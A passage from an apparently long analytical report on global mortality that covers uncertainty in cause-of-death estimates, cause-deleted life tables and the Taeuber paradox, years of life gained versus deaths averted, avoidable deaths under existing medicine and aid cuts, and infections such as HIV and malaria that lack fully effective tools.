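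The criticism that the estimates are falsely precise now applies less to the worst-documented causes. For 2021, the study's uncertainty interval was 265,000 to 1.4 million for malaria deaths in sub-Saharan Africa and 0.5 million to 5.1 million for dementia deaths worldwide. In high-income countries, where doctors certify nearly every death, the dementia interval was still 0.2 million to 1.9 million. Even when a death is registered, a doctor may be unable to tell which of several illnesses killed an 88-year-old woman.

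### Which of the four groups are firm

The estimate for noncommunicable diseases as a whole is the most reliable of any group. Naghavi and colleagues put these deaths at 43.8 to 46.0 million in 2023. That interval understates the real uncertainty, but many of the deaths occur in countries with registration or national samples. The estimate for injuries, 4.4 to 5.3 million, is fairly reliable because relatives seldom mistake a road crash or a drowning for an illness, though they may hide a suicide.

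Estimates of deaths from communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes are less certain, because so many of these deaths occur in the countries with the fewest records. We can use the Maputo study to make a crude guess at the possible error. The software attributed 64 per cent of deaths to infections, excluding adults for whom it reached no conclusion, while the autopsies attributed 71 per cent, a gap of about eight points before rounding. If the same gap held across Jha's 25 million poorly documented deaths, two million deaths would move from the noncommunicable group to the communicable one. That is a fifth of the communicable group but less than a twentieth of the noncommunicable group. Data from one hospital cannot establish the size of the error, or even its direction elsewhere, so two million is better read as a possible error either way.

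The split between noncommunicable deaths before and after age 70 is also uncertain, in this case because it relies on assumed averages. Reasonable changes to those averages shifted it by up to three million deaths.

Counting a death in the wrong group changes the estimate of avertable deaths only by the difference between the two groups' avertable shares, the fractions of deaths that a new treatment would prevent if everyone who needed it had it. The table uses a large assumed difference of 50 percentage points.

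| Dividing line | Deaths possibly on the wrong side (millions) | Change in avertable deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Communicable causes and noncommunicable disease | 2 | 1 |
| Noncommunicable disease before and after 70 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Injuries and everything else | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If all three errors were in the same direction, the estimate would change by 2.75 million deaths, or under 5 per cent of the world total. The error for a single disease can be proportionally far larger. The top of the 2023 interval for malaria is nearly five times the bottom, so an estimate of the lives a perfect malaria vaccine would save each year could be wrong by a factor of two or more even if the rest of the calculation were right.

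## Deaths averted, deaths postponed and years of life gained

An averted death is one that does not happen in a given year because of an intervention. The person still dies later, so every averted death is also a postponed death. If a perfect cure for cancer reached every patient in the world tomorrow, it would avert about 10.6 million deaths over the following year, going by the 2023 counts. But the people saved could still die of heart disease, stroke, dementia or pneumonia, and many of them are already old, so the value of the cure depends on how long it postpones their deaths.

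Demographers use the term "competing risks" for the causes of death that a person faces at the same time. A man who dies of cancer at 74 might otherwise have had a fatal stroke at 79. Curing his cancer would give him five more years and add one to the count of stroke deaths.

### Taking one cause out of a life table

A life table follows an imaginary group of people from birth, or from some later age, and applies today's death rate at each age until everyone has died. To estimate what a cure would do, demographers build a cause-deleted life table, which repeats the calculation without one cause of death. If m(x) is the death rate from all causes at age x, and mᵢ(x) is the death rate from cause i, the new rate is

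m₋ᵢ(x) = m(x) − mᵢ(x)

The chance of surviving ten years at a constant yearly death rate m is e^(−10m). Lowering the death rate at one age therefore lets more people reach the next age, where they die of the remaining causes at the usual rates.

The table applies this to 1,000 people who reach 70. The rates are invented, but they are roughly those of a rich country.

| Age | Yearly death rate, all causes | Yearly death rate, cancer | Deaths with cancer | Deaths without cancer |
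|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–79 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 295 | 213 |
| 80–89 | 9% | 2% | 418 | 396 |
| 90 and over | 25% | 2% | 287 | 391 |
| **Total** | | | **1,000** | **1,000** |

Cancer kills 209 of the 1,000 people. Without it, all 1,000 still die, but more of them die after 90. A 70-year-old can expect to live 16.2 more years instead of 14.2. This two-year gain is an average over all 1,000 people, including the 791 who would have died of something else. The 209 who would have died of cancer gain nearly ten years each.

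Now suppose heart and artery disease kills 1, 3 and 9 per cent of people a year in the three age bands. Removing it alone adds 3.1 years. Removing it along with cancer adds 6.4 years, more than the 5.2-year sum of the two separate gains. Each cure adds more years when combined with the other, because a person saved from cancer no longer dies of a heart attack soon afterwards. Estimates that remove one disease at a time therefore understate the effect of curing many at once, which is what people who expect a great deal from advanced AI have in mind.

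### The Taeuber paradox

Published estimates of the gain in real populations are also small. At American death rates around 2000, eliminating heart disease would have added almost 4 years to life expectancy at birth and eliminating cancer more than 3, according to *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), from the National Center for Health Statistics. Yet at those rates 31 per cent of newborns would eventually die of heart disease and 22 per cent of cancer. *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* calculated that in Liangshan, a poor prefecture in south-west China where life expectancy was 76.25 years in 2020, eliminating heart disease would have added 2.8 years and eliminating cancer 1.8.

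The benefit of removing a cause of death depends on how long the people saved live before something else kills them. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make if Cancer Were Eradicated?*, used this point to resolve what he named the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber, who had drawn attention to it. Cancer then caused about 18 per cent of American deaths, so a cure should cut deaths by 18 per cent. But everyone dies eventually, so a cure should in the long run change only what people die of. For American men at 1964 death rates, removing cancer added 2.265 years of life, or about 3 per cent.

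Keyfitz also calculated that, in the United States in 1964, cutting the risk of death from every cause by 1 per cent at every age would have lengthened men's lives by only 0.2 per cent and women's by less. The gain would be 1 per cent if the risk of death were the same at all ages, but the risk rises so steeply in old age that people saved at 75 or 80 soon face a much higher one.

The paradox applies to diseases of old age. In rural South Africa, HIV and tuberculosis killed young adults who would otherwise have lived for decades. At the height of the HIV epidemic, in 2004 to 2007, removing deaths from both diseases would have added 10 years to a 15-year-old boy's life expectancy and 14.7 years to a girl's, according to *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa*. By 2017 and 2018, after deaths from both diseases had fallen, removing the rest would have added about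 three years.

### Why the published gains are probably too high

The people a cure saves are often less healthy than others of their age, but a standard cause-deleted life table assumes they are equally healthy. Smoking causes heart disease, lung cancer and chronic lung disease, so a smoker who survives a heart attack has an unusually high risk of dying of something else. Keyfitz therefore treated his results as upper limits.

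Mackenbach, Kunst and colleagues (1999), in *Gains in life expectancy after elimination of major causes of death*, tried to measure the effect. They read 5,975 Dutch death certificates from 1990 and recorded every other condition that could have killed the person later. People who had died of heart and artery disease had many more such conditions than people who had died of cancer. By the standard method, eliminating heart and artery disease would add 4.9 years to men's life expectancy, and eliminating cancer would add 3.8. Correcting for the other conditions reduced the gain for heart and artery disease to 4.0 years. For women it fell from 4.5 to 3.4 years, the same as for cancer.

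The correction affects only the comparison between diseases. Death certificates cover only people who died, so the researchers could not tell how much sicker cancer patients were than living people of the same age. They left the cancer figure unchanged, though it is probably too high as well. *Comprehensive Risk Factor Profiles, Coronary Heart Disease, and Life Expectancy* compared 50-year-old cancer survivors with similar people who had never had cancer, and found that the survivors' life expectancy was about six to nine years shorter. The gap was smallest among survivors whose other health risks, such as smoking and high blood pressure, were under control. Some of the gap comes from cancer returning, which a true cure would prevent, so it would be smaller for cured patients.

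### Death risk that doubles every eight years

The gains are small because the risks of nearly all the diseases of old age rise together, growing exponentially with age as in the Gompertz model. Above the age of 35, the overall death rate doubles about every ten years, according to *Predictive implications of Gompertz's law* (Richmond and Roehner, 2015). That is slower than the seven-year doubling for cancer and heart disease. The doubling time also varies by country and sex, and eight years is a reasonable middle value. *Is cancer a disease that can be cured?* (2016) finds the same exponential rise in most individual diseases, though at different speeds. So a person who escapes one of them at 80 is at an age when the others are also common.

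If risk doubles every eight years, a general improvement in medicine that halved it at every age would give each person the risk that someone eight years younger has now. With American death rates in old age, a 30-year-old would gain 7.8 years. An 80-year-old would gain only about 4.5, because part of the benefit comes from lower risk at ages she has already passed. World life expectancy would rise from 73 to about 81.

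Heart disease and cancer account for about half of American deaths, so removing both would roughly halve the risk of death and add nearly eight years of life. Even cutting the risk to a tenth at every age would add at most 27 years, because a tenfold cut is only a little more than three halvings, each of which adds about eight years. Slowing the rise in risk with age, rather than only lowering the risk at every age, could add much more.

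The Gompertz curve is less reliable at the oldest ages. Richmond and Roehner find that it still holds past 100, but *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review, reports that the rise in death rates slows after about 80. If the rise does slow, postponing a very old person's death would add somewhat more life than the curve implies.

Advances against cancer and dementia could lower death rates and raise life expectancy further, according to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. The paper recounts that in the 1960s, after rich countries had nearly eradicated many infections, many people believed that death rates could fall little further. Deaths from heart disease then dropped sharply, and life expectancy kept rising. In Japan, eliminating cancer would have added 2.0 years to men's life expectancy in 1965 and 3.8 years in 1995, according to *Analysis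 of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*. Stroke limited life expectancy more than cancer did in 1965, and as fewer people died of it, more lived long enough to benefit from a cancer cure.

### What happens to yearly deaths after a cure

At first, a cure reduces total deaths by almost the full number the disease was causing. Keyfitz estimated that if a cure saved the 30,000 Americans who would die of cancer in the next month, only about 24 of them would die of something else within that month. Deaths from other causes among the people saved come later and build up over decades.

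Suppose that each year 1,000 people in the invented population turn 70 and 1,000 people over 70 die. Then a cure for cancer arrives and stays available.

| Time since the cure | Yearly deaths over age 70 |
|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 |
| Immediately after | 791 |
| 10 years | 913 |
| 20 years | 981 |
| 30 years | 998 |

After thirty years the number of deaths has almost returned to its old level, although the cure still works perfectly and saves more than 200 people a year from cancer. The population over 70 has grown by 14 per cent, from about 14,200 to 16,200, and people who reach 70 live two years longer on average. Judging by the number of deaths alone, someone would conclude that the cure had stopped working.

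If the same cure arrives a year late, 209 people die of cancer that year who would otherwise have died over the following decades. The total number of deaths is eventually the same, but those people have lost about 2,000 years of life between them, and that loss is never made up.

### A newborn and an 88-year-old

Suppose one new drug would save a newborn with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and another would save a woman of 88 with heart failure. The two drugs do equally well when measured by deaths averted.

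Counting years of life lost gives a different result. The Global Burden of Disease study measures everyone against the same life expectancy for their age, however poor or ill they are. By that standard, the baby loses about 90 years and the woman perhaps six.

Years of life gained measure how much longer a treatment would let these patients live. The baby would live about 73 years at worldwide death rates, and perhaps ten fewer in a poor country. For the woman, a US life table in *Increases in United States life expectancy through reductions in injury-related death* gives an average of 7.0 remaining years at age 84, and extending the table gives a little over five at 88. But she has heart failure, and if the drug prevents this death and leaves her with three times the usual risk of dying for her age, she can expect about two more years.

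| Measure | Newborn with sepsis | Woman of 88 with heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted | 1 | 1 |
| Years of life lost | about 90 | about 6 |
| Years of life gained | about 73 | about 2 |

By the three measures, the baby's treatment is therefore worth the same as the woman's, fifteen times as much, or more than thirty times as much. The last ratio depends on a guess about her health and on medicine staying as it is. If advanced AI soon produced treatments for ageing that worked in very old people, two extra years might let her live to receive them and gain decades.

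### Counting deaths or counting years

A good reason to count every death equally is that each person has one life, and an 88-year-old may want to go on living as much as anyone. Weighting deaths by years gives less protection to old people. If the measure is the years each person would actually gain, it also gives less protection to people who are poor, disabled or chronically ill, because they can expect to live fewer years. Those who are poor or ill may be so because others have treated them unfairly. Deaths are also easier to count than years gained, which depend on predictions of how long each person would otherwise have lived.

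The case for counting years is that death deprives a person of the life they would have had. Counting deaths averted gives the same weight to postponing a death by two weeks as to saving a child who lives for decades more. It can also count the same person more than once. If doctors save a woman from heart failure in March, pneumonia in July and a fall in November, and she dies the following January, they have averted three deaths and she has gained ten months.

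Economists usually count years when they put a value on medical research. In *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) project 30.7 million American cancer deaths between 2030 and 2064. They convert these to 380 million years of life, about 12 for each death, or 4.9 million full lifetimes. They acknowledge that this method values saving a child more than saving an older person. Converted in the same way, the 1.81 billion years of life lost worldwide in 2023 equal the deaths of about 20 million newborns, compared with the sixty million people who die each year.

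Years of life gained are the better measure of the harm from delay, mainly because a delay changes when people die and not how many eventually do. The number of deaths during the delay is still worth reporting alongside the years, since it shows how many people miss out on the treatment, and anyone who gives every death equal moral weight will want it. A comparison between delay and the risk of extinction has to use the same measure for both. Bostrom's 2003 essay put the loss from extinction at about 40 years for each person then alive. The average death in 2023 took away about 30 years of life, even by the Global Burden of Disease study's generous standard, and a death from noncommunicable disease at 70 or over took away about 12. Comparing a year's ordinary deaths with the risk of extinction by number of deaths therefore makes the delay look about a third worse than comparing them by years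 lost. For deaths from noncommunicable disease at 70 or over, the largest group, the exaggeration is more than threefold unless the new medicine can also slow or reverse ageing.

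## Deaths that existing medicine already prevents elsewhere

At 2019 death rates, a newborn in sub-Saharan Africa had a 52 per cent chance of dying before the age of 70, compared with 15 per cent in western Europe or Canada, according to *Global health 2050*, a *Lancet* commission report (Jamison, Summers and colleagues, 2024). Doctors in both places have access to the same medical knowledge, so most of the difference must come from something other than missing science. The delivery gap is the number of deaths that existing medicine and public health would prevent if they reached everyone.

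### Preventable and treatable deaths

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls a death preventable if public health measures could have kept the person from falling ill or being injured. It calls a death treatable if timely and effective health care could have saved the person afterwards. It counts both kinds as avoidable if the person was under 75. In 2023, more than 3 million people in 36 member countries died of avoidable causes, at a rate of 145 per 100,000 for preventable causes and 77 per 100,000 for treatable ones.

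Statisticians arrive at these numbers by listing whole diseases as preventable, treatable or both. Heart disease and stroke are on both lists, according to Euronews (2025). Some choices are close to arbitrary. Canada's statisticians used to class every tuberculosis death as treatable, but in 2022 they reclassified half of them as preventable to match the OECD, according to CIHI's *Summary of Revisions to Avoidable Mortality Indicators, 2022* (2022). They also moved malaria to the preventable list because preventing infection removes the need for treatment. Pancreatic cancer and Alzheimer's disease are on neither list, according to *Spatial Differences in Avoidable Mortality Across 581 European Districts, 2002–2019*, because medicine can do little about them yet.

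Lists of avoidable causes of death can make the delivery gap look larger than it is. *Healthcare Deserts and Avoidable Mortality in Mexico* calculates that 81.2 per cent of people who died before 75 in Mexico between 2015 and 2024 died of a listed cause. That does not mean Mexico could have saved them all, since no country has reduced its heart disease deaths to zero. But countries can reduce deaths from the listed causes. In South Korea, the death rate from avoidable causes fell by 64.6 per cent between 1997–2001 and 2017–2021, compared with 36.6 per cent for all other causes, according to *Avoidable Mortality in Korea 1997–2001*. The fall in the death rate from other causes also suggests that the lists lag behind medicine.

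### Poor care and no care

To estimate how many deaths a country could realistically avoid, researchers need a standard that another country has met. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) used 23 rich countries with strong health systems as the standard for 137 low- and middle-income countries. It covered 61 conditions that health care can treat without advanced technology, and mostly counted deaths before age 75.

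To illustrate their method with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people in a poor country have heart attacks in a year and 300 of them die.

1. Heart attacks are a fifth rarer in the rich countries. Public health could therefore have prevented 200 of the attacks, and with them 60 deaths.
2. Of the other 800 patients, 240 died, or 30 per cent. In the rich countries only 10 per cent would have died, or 80 people, so good health care could have averted 160 deaths.
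3. Surveys show that 40 per cent of people, or 320 of the 800, don't use health services. No one records how often they die, so the researchers borrow a high death rate from one of the worse-performing countries in the region. If the rate is 37.5 per cent, 120 of them died, against 32 with good care. Lack of care therefore explains 88 of the 160 deaths.
4. The remaining 72 people got care, but it was poor.

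In 2016, 19.3 million people died of the 61 conditions, 15.6 million more than would have died at rich-country death rates. Public health measures could have prevented 7.0 million of these excess deaths, and health care could have averted the other 8.6 million. Of those 8.6 million people, 5.0 million had used health services and 3.6 million had not.

The researchers' uncertainty interval for the 8.6 million is very narrow, from 8.5 to 8.8 million. Changing their assumptions moves the estimate much further.

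| Assumption | Deaths health care could avert (millions) | From poor care | From no care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 8.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| Standard set by China, Cuba, Costa Rica and Chile | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Prevention estimated from risk factors, not from numbers of cases | 7.0 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Only 41 conditions that need basic care | 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| No deduction for what public health could prevent | 13.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

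Poor care kills more people than lack of care in every row, but the split depends on what counts as using care. For chronic conditions, the researchers counted anyone who had visited a health facility in the past year as using care. A man who went to a clinic with a cough and later died of untreated high blood pressure would count as a victim of poor care, because the clinic should have measured his blood pressure. This may partly explain why they attribute 84 per cent of the 2.8 million avertable deaths from heart and artery disease to poor care. Some of their survey data on service use also dated from 2002 and 2003.

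An Indian programme provides more direct evidence that access alone is not enough. Janani Suraksha Yojana paid more than 50 million women to give birth in health facilities. Kruk and colleagues report that the payments did not improve the survival of mothers or newborns, and that many of the births took place in centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications.

### The lowest death rates anywhere

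*The Economic Value of Avoidable Mortality*, a chapter by Chang, Stevens and colleagues in a World Bank collection, estimates avoidable deaths without using causes of death, which many countries record badly. For each age group, it takes the lowest death rate in any country with good records and more than a million people, and counts all deaths above that rate, in every country, as avoidable. Japanese women most often had the lowest rate, followed by women in Hong Kong.

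By this standard, 40 million of the 58.1 million deaths in 2019 (69 per cent) were avoidable. The share was 91 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and 42 per cent in high-income countries. It was above 70 per cent in every age group under 80 and 43 per cent among people aged 80 and over.

The estimate is too high as a measure of what today's medicine could do. It combines the best results of different countries into a life expectancy of 88.5 years, higher than any single country had reached. It also compares men with women. The researchers defend this by arguing that men mostly die earlier because they smoke, drink and injure themselves more, and that where men and women live similarly, women outlive men by only one or two years. But no clinic can give a 60-year-old man who has smoked since he was 17 the same risks as a Japanese woman who never smoked. When the researchers compared men only with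 the longest-lived men, the avoidable share fell to 59 per cent, or about 34 million deaths.

### Halving death before 70

To close the gap at a realistic pace, Jamison and colleagues propose that each country halve its probability of death before 70 between 2019 and 2050. The global probability would fall from 31 per cent to about 15 per cent, the level of western Europe and Canada in 2019.

"Global health 2050", a 2024 Lancet Commission report, argues that countries can halve the probability of dying before 70 by 2050 if they concentrate on fifteen conditions. Eight are infections and conditions of pregnancy, birth and the first weeks of life. The other seven are heart attacks and strokes caused by clots, strokes caused by bleeding, diseases strongly linked to tobacco, cancers and other diseases that follow infections, diabetes, road injuries and suicide. Together the fifteen account for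 about 80 per cent of the difference in life expectancy between most regions and western Europe and Canada. In the half century before 2019, 37 countries halved the probability of dying before 70 within 31 years, including Vietnam, where it started high, and Italy, where it started low.

About 29.5 million people died before 70 in 2023. Halving the probability of dying before 70 would require death rates below that age to fall by roughly 55 per cent, which at 2023 numbers would avert about 16 million deaths a year. Much of this would happen without any special effort, since the probability was falling by 1.4 per cent a year before the pandemic and at that pace would reach 20 per cent by 2050. Jamison and colleagues also expect new vaccines, drugs and tests to speed up the decline, so the 16 million includes some deaths that only new discoveries could avert.

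### Children

Researchers have compared delivering existing measures with discovering new ones most directly for children. In 2003, researchers estimated in *The Lancet* that existing measures, such as breastfeeding, rehydration for diarrhoea, mosquito nets and antibiotics for pneumonia, would prevent 63 per cent of deaths under the age of five if nearly every child received them. More than ten million young children were dying each year, so the measures would have saved over six million a year.

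In 2007, Leroy and colleagues examined grants from the two largest non-profit funders of health research, the US National Institutes of Health and the Gates Foundation, and found that 97 per cent went to developing new technologies. *Setting Priorities in Child Health Research Investments for South Africa* summarises their estimate that these technologies could cut child deaths by 22 per cent, a third of the reduction that full use of existing technologies would achieve. The comparison somewhat favours existing technologies because it assumes that they reach almost every child, which no poor country had come near achieving.

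Expert panels reached a similar view. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* reports that all five of the WHO's exercises to rank research on the main causes of child death largely favoured research on health policy and health systems. However, *Setting research priorities to reduce global mortality from preterm birth* explains that the panel on premature birth was looking for ways to reduce deaths by 2015, not for the long-term solutions with the most potential. Inventions that take fifteen years to develop therefore had little chance of ranking highly.

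Child deaths have since fallen by more than half, to 4.67 million in 2023. This is strong evidence that much of the gap identified in 2003 was real. Better delivery of existing medicine doesn't explain the whole fall, though, because children also benefited from new products such as the rotavirus vaccines against diarrhoea, which American and European regulators licensed in 2006. The remaining deaths are harder to prevent. Conditions of the first weeks of life kill 1.63 million babies a year, more than a third of the total. A health worker can give a vaccine in a few minutes, but a very premature baby needs warmth, oxygen and skilled nursing day and night. Even so, more than half of deaths in early childhood come from conditions that simple and affordable measures could prevent or treat, according to *Amenable Mortality in Children under 5*.

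### Why death rates fell in poor countries

Whether discovery or money matters more for the remaining deaths depends partly on what reduced earlier ones. In 1975 the American demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per head. Life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries but levelled off among rich ones. Countries in the 1960s also had longer life expectancies than countries with the same income in the 1930s. Preston estimated that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 per cent of the increase in world life expectancy between those decades, and he credited the rest to other factors, such as vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides.

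Later work has mostly agreed. Jamison and colleagues cite an earlier study, also led by Jamison, in which the spread of new health technologies explains about 80 per cent of the fall in under-five death rates across 95 low- and middle-income countries. However, economists often measure technology's contribution as whatever income and schooling leave unexplained, and that remainder can also include the effects of better government and cleaner water.

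Others give income more weight. In 1996, Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers, who later helped lead the *Global health 2050* commission, argued that richer countries are healthier because they are richer. They attributed more than half a million child deaths in 1990 to poor economic growth in the 1980s. *Amenable Mortality in Children under 5* cites an estimate that a 5 per cent fall in income per head in 2020 would have caused about 283,000 additional deaths among young children.

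Schooling and capable government matter as well. By one estimate that Jamison and colleagues cite, twelve years of schooling lower an adult's risk of death by a quarter, perhaps because educated people earn more and know more about health. Bangladesh, China, Colombia and Iran have much less premature death than their incomes predict, while Kenya, Nigeria, Russia and the United States have more. In 2019, people in China and the United States were about equally likely to die before 70, although Americans were far richer. Jamison and colleagues think the successful countries have all invested in primary care close to where people live.

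None of these findings shows that a lack of new discoveries is what holds poor countries back now. The technology that moved Preston's curve was mostly known in rich countries before it spread to poor ones, so "technology" in these studies usually means the adoption of things that already existed. Even if technology accounts for 80 per cent of the fall in child deaths, adoption may still be the limit today. The evidence does suggest that people in poor countries can live long lives before their countries become rich.

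### The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

A sudden funding cut is a good test of whether money limits survival, because medical knowledge stays the same. In 2024 Jamison and colleagues warned that PEPFAR, the American programme that pays for HIV treatment in poor countries, was in jeopardy after Congress renewed it for one year instead of the usual five. In January 2025 the US government froze most foreign aid, and by July it had closed its aid agency, USAID. Britain, France and Germany also cut their aid budgets.

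Cavalcanti and colleagues projected in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the American aid cuts would cause more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. That is roughly 2.5 million a year, or 4 per cent of the world's deaths. They based the projection on a comparison of death rates in countries that had received different amounts of USAID money since 2001. Their model implies that the agency had been preventing more than four million deaths a year, which seems high. Countries that received more American aid may also have had more help from other donors or more competent health ministries, and a statistical comparison can't fully separate these effects from USAID's.

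The Gates Foundation published a smaller figure in December 2025 that is probably easier to defend. It estimated that about 200,000 more children under five would die in 2025 than in 2024, the first yearly rise this century. This figure also comes from a model rather than a count of deaths. The countries that depended most on aid register few of their deaths, so direct evidence will come slowly, mostly from household surveys in which mothers report their children's births and deaths.

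If the projections are even roughly right, money limits how many deaths programmes that supply HIV drugs, mosquito nets and vaccines can prevent, since an HIV patient who stops getting pills can die within a few years of a disease that doctors know how to control. The cuts are weaker evidence of what additional money would do. The five million people who, by Kruk and colleagues' estimate, died after receiving poor care needed better-trained and better-supervised staff, which donors find harder to buy than drugs.

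### Deaths that need delivery

Research can still help people whom existing medicine doesn't reach. Before the pandemic, about 2.9 million people a year had undiagnosed tuberculosis, according to Jamison and colleagues. Researchers are developing tests that use a tongue swab instead of coughed-up sputum, which children often can't produce. A death counts as "needs delivery" if existing medicine would have been enough to prevent it, even if a simpler product would have made delivery easier.

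The table gives a range for the number of such deaths each year, using the four groups that do not overlap.

| Group | Deaths in 2023 (millions) | Need delivery, low | Need delivery, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes | 10.3 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Injuries | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Noncommunicable disease before 70 | about 19 | 6 | 12 |
| Noncommunicable disease at 70 and over | about 26 | 1 | 12 |
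| **Total** | **about 60** | **about 15** | **about 35** |

The low total is slightly below Kruk and colleagues' 15.6 million because fewer people now die of infections and in childbirth than in 2016. They published only some of their figures by cause, so the split between the four groups is partly a judgement. The total leaves out rich countries and nearly everyone over 75, so the true number is almost certainly higher.

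The high total comes from Chang, Stevens and colleagues. Applying their avoidable share for each age group to the 2023 deaths gives about 41 million. Comparing men with men and women with women lowers this to about 35 million, mostly because of noncommunicable diseases and injuries, which kill more men. The true number is probably well below even this, because reaching 35 million would require undoing the effects of decades of smoking, poor diet and dirty air.

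The two columns are nearly the same for infections, childbirth and early infancy, where existing measures would prevent most deaths. More than half of the difference between the totals comes from deaths from noncommunicable disease at 70 or over. How many of these existing medicine could prevent depends largely on how far cheap drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, and a lifetime without tobacco, would lower the risks of a 78-year-old in Cairo towards those of a 78-year-old in Tokyo. Better delivery of today's medicine would still leave between 25 and 45 million deaths a year.

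## Infections without an effective vaccine or cure

Existing medicine, if it reached everyone, would prevent 6.5 to 8 million of the 10.3 million yearly deaths from communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional causes. The other 2.3 to 3.8 million deaths are either preventable only with a better vaccine, drug or test, or not preventable at all.

The table sorts the main fatal infections by the best existing tool against each. An effective tool is a vaccine that prevents nearly all severe illness, or a treatment that saves nearly everyone who receives it in time. A partial tool lowers the risk, controls the infection without clearing it, or works against only some of the germs responsible.

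| Infection | Deaths in 2023 (millions) | Main existing tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective vaccine or cure** | **about 3.4** | |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.11 | Rehydration, rotavirus and cholera vaccines |
| Tuberculosis, treatable with standard drugs | 0.91 | Several months of antibiotics |
| Malaria | 0.67 | Drugs that cure it, mosquito nets, partly effective vaccines |
| Pneumococcal pneumonia | about 0.6 | Vaccine, antibiotics |
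| Measles | 0.14 | Vaccine |
| **Partial tool only** | **about 3.8** | |
| Other pneumonia, bacterial and viral | about 1.9 | Antibiotics, oxygen, flu vaccines |
| HIV | 0.83 | Lifelong drugs |
| Covid-19 | 0.80 | Vaccines, antiviral drugs |
| Newborn sepsis | about 0.2 | Antibiotics that often fail |
| Tuberculosis resistant to standard drugs | about 0.1 | Newer drug combinations |
| **No specific tool** | **probably under 0.2** | Nursing care only, as for Nipah virus and many viral infections of the brain |

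Most counts come from Naghavi and colleagues. The pneumococcal figure is the 2023 total of pneumonia deaths multiplied by the germ's share of such deaths in 2021, about 23 per cent. The figures for newborn sepsis and the bottom row are rough.

Very few people die of infections that medicine can do nothing about. Death rates have also fallen fastest for the infections we have good tools against. Between 1990 and 2023, the age-standardised death rate from diarrhoea fell from 67.4 to 14.2 per 100,000, and the rate from measles fell from 18.1 to 2.2. The rate from HIV was higher in 2023 than in 1990, though far below its peak.

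Some infections kill through diseases that the Global Burden of Disease study classes as noncommunicable. Hepatitis B killed 628,000 people in 2023 and hepatitis C killed 497,000, mostly through cirrhosis and liver cancer. Rheumatic heart disease, which can follow an untreated throat infection, killed 389,000. Doctors have a good vaccine for hepatitis B, a cure for hepatitis C and penicillin for the throat infection, so preventing most of these deaths also depends on getting these to the people who need them.

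### HIV: a virus that hides and changes

HIV copies its genes into the DNA of the immune cells it infects. Most of those cells soon die, but a few become dormant and survive for years. A dormant cell makes no virus, so HIV drugs, which block steps in virus production, have no effect on it, and the immune system does not recognise it as infected. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University estimated in 2003 that this latent reservoir halves only about every 44 months in patients on treatment. Clearing a million such cells would take about twenty halvings, or more than seventy years. If a patient stops treatment, the virus usually returns within weeks. Doctors have apparently cured about ten people, nearly all with bone marrow transplants for blood cancer, which are too dangerous for patients who don't otherwise need them.

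HIV makes a copying error in roughly one of every three new copies, and its surface protein can differ by up to 35 per cent between strains, so antibodies that block one strain often fail to block another. In a trial of 16,402 adults in Thailand, reported in 2009, a vaccine lowered the risk of infection by 31 per cent. An adapted version gave no protection in South Africa, and the researchers stopped that trial in 2020. Two trials of a vaccine built from a mix of strains also failed, one in 2021 and the other in 2023.

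Drugs to prevent HIV have worked much better. Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, disrupts the protein shell around the virus's genes, and one injection under the skin lasts six months. The PURPOSE 1 trial enrolled 5,338 young women in South Africa and Uganda. None of the 2,134 who received lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 55 of about 3,200 who were offered one of two daily pills. Most women offered pills did not take them regularly, which explains much of the difference. In PURPOSE 2, mostly among men who have sex with men, 2 of 2,179 people on the injection caught HIV, compared with 9 of 1,086 on pills. American regulators approved the drug for prevention in June 2025, and the first African countries received supplies that November.

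Lenacapavir could prevent a great many HIV infections, but it adds little to the number of deaths that only new science could prevent, because existing pills would keep most people with HIV alive if they took them for life. A vaccine or cure would help the rest, who start treatment too late, carry resistant virus or can't stay on the drugs.

### Malaria: a parasite with several forms

The malaria parasite has more than 5,000 genes, compared with HIV's nine, and changes form as it moves through the body. An infected mosquito injects a small number of parasites, which reach the liver within about an hour. There they multiply for about a week without causing symptoms, and tens of thousands emerge from each infected liver cell. They invade red blood cells, burst them and invade more. This cycle takes about two days and causes the illness. Some parasites turn into a sexual form that infects the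 next mosquito. Each form has different proteins on its surface, so antibodies against one do little against the next. In the blood stage, the parasite can also switch among about sixty versions of one of its main surface proteins.

Both approved malaria vaccines, RTS,S and R21, train the immune system to attack the form of the parasite that the mosquito injects. The antibodies can work only in the first hour after the bite, and a single parasite that gets through can start an infection. Protection therefore depends on very high antibody levels, which drop within months.

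The main trial of the malaria vaccine RTS,S enrolled 15,459 infants and young children at eleven African sites from 2009. Among those who got the first dose between five and seventeen months of age, four doses prevented 36 per cent of malaria episodes over about four years. When the WHO piloted the vaccine in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi, deaths from causes other than injury fell by 13 per cent among eligible children. The phase 3 trial of another vaccine, R21, the large kind of trial that regulators rely on, covered about 4,800 children in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Mali and Tanzania. Over the first year, R21 prevented 75 per cent of episodes where children got their doses just before the malaria season and 68 per cent where doses were timed by the child's age. R21's figures look much better, but they cover a shorter period, and no large trial had compared the two vaccines directly.

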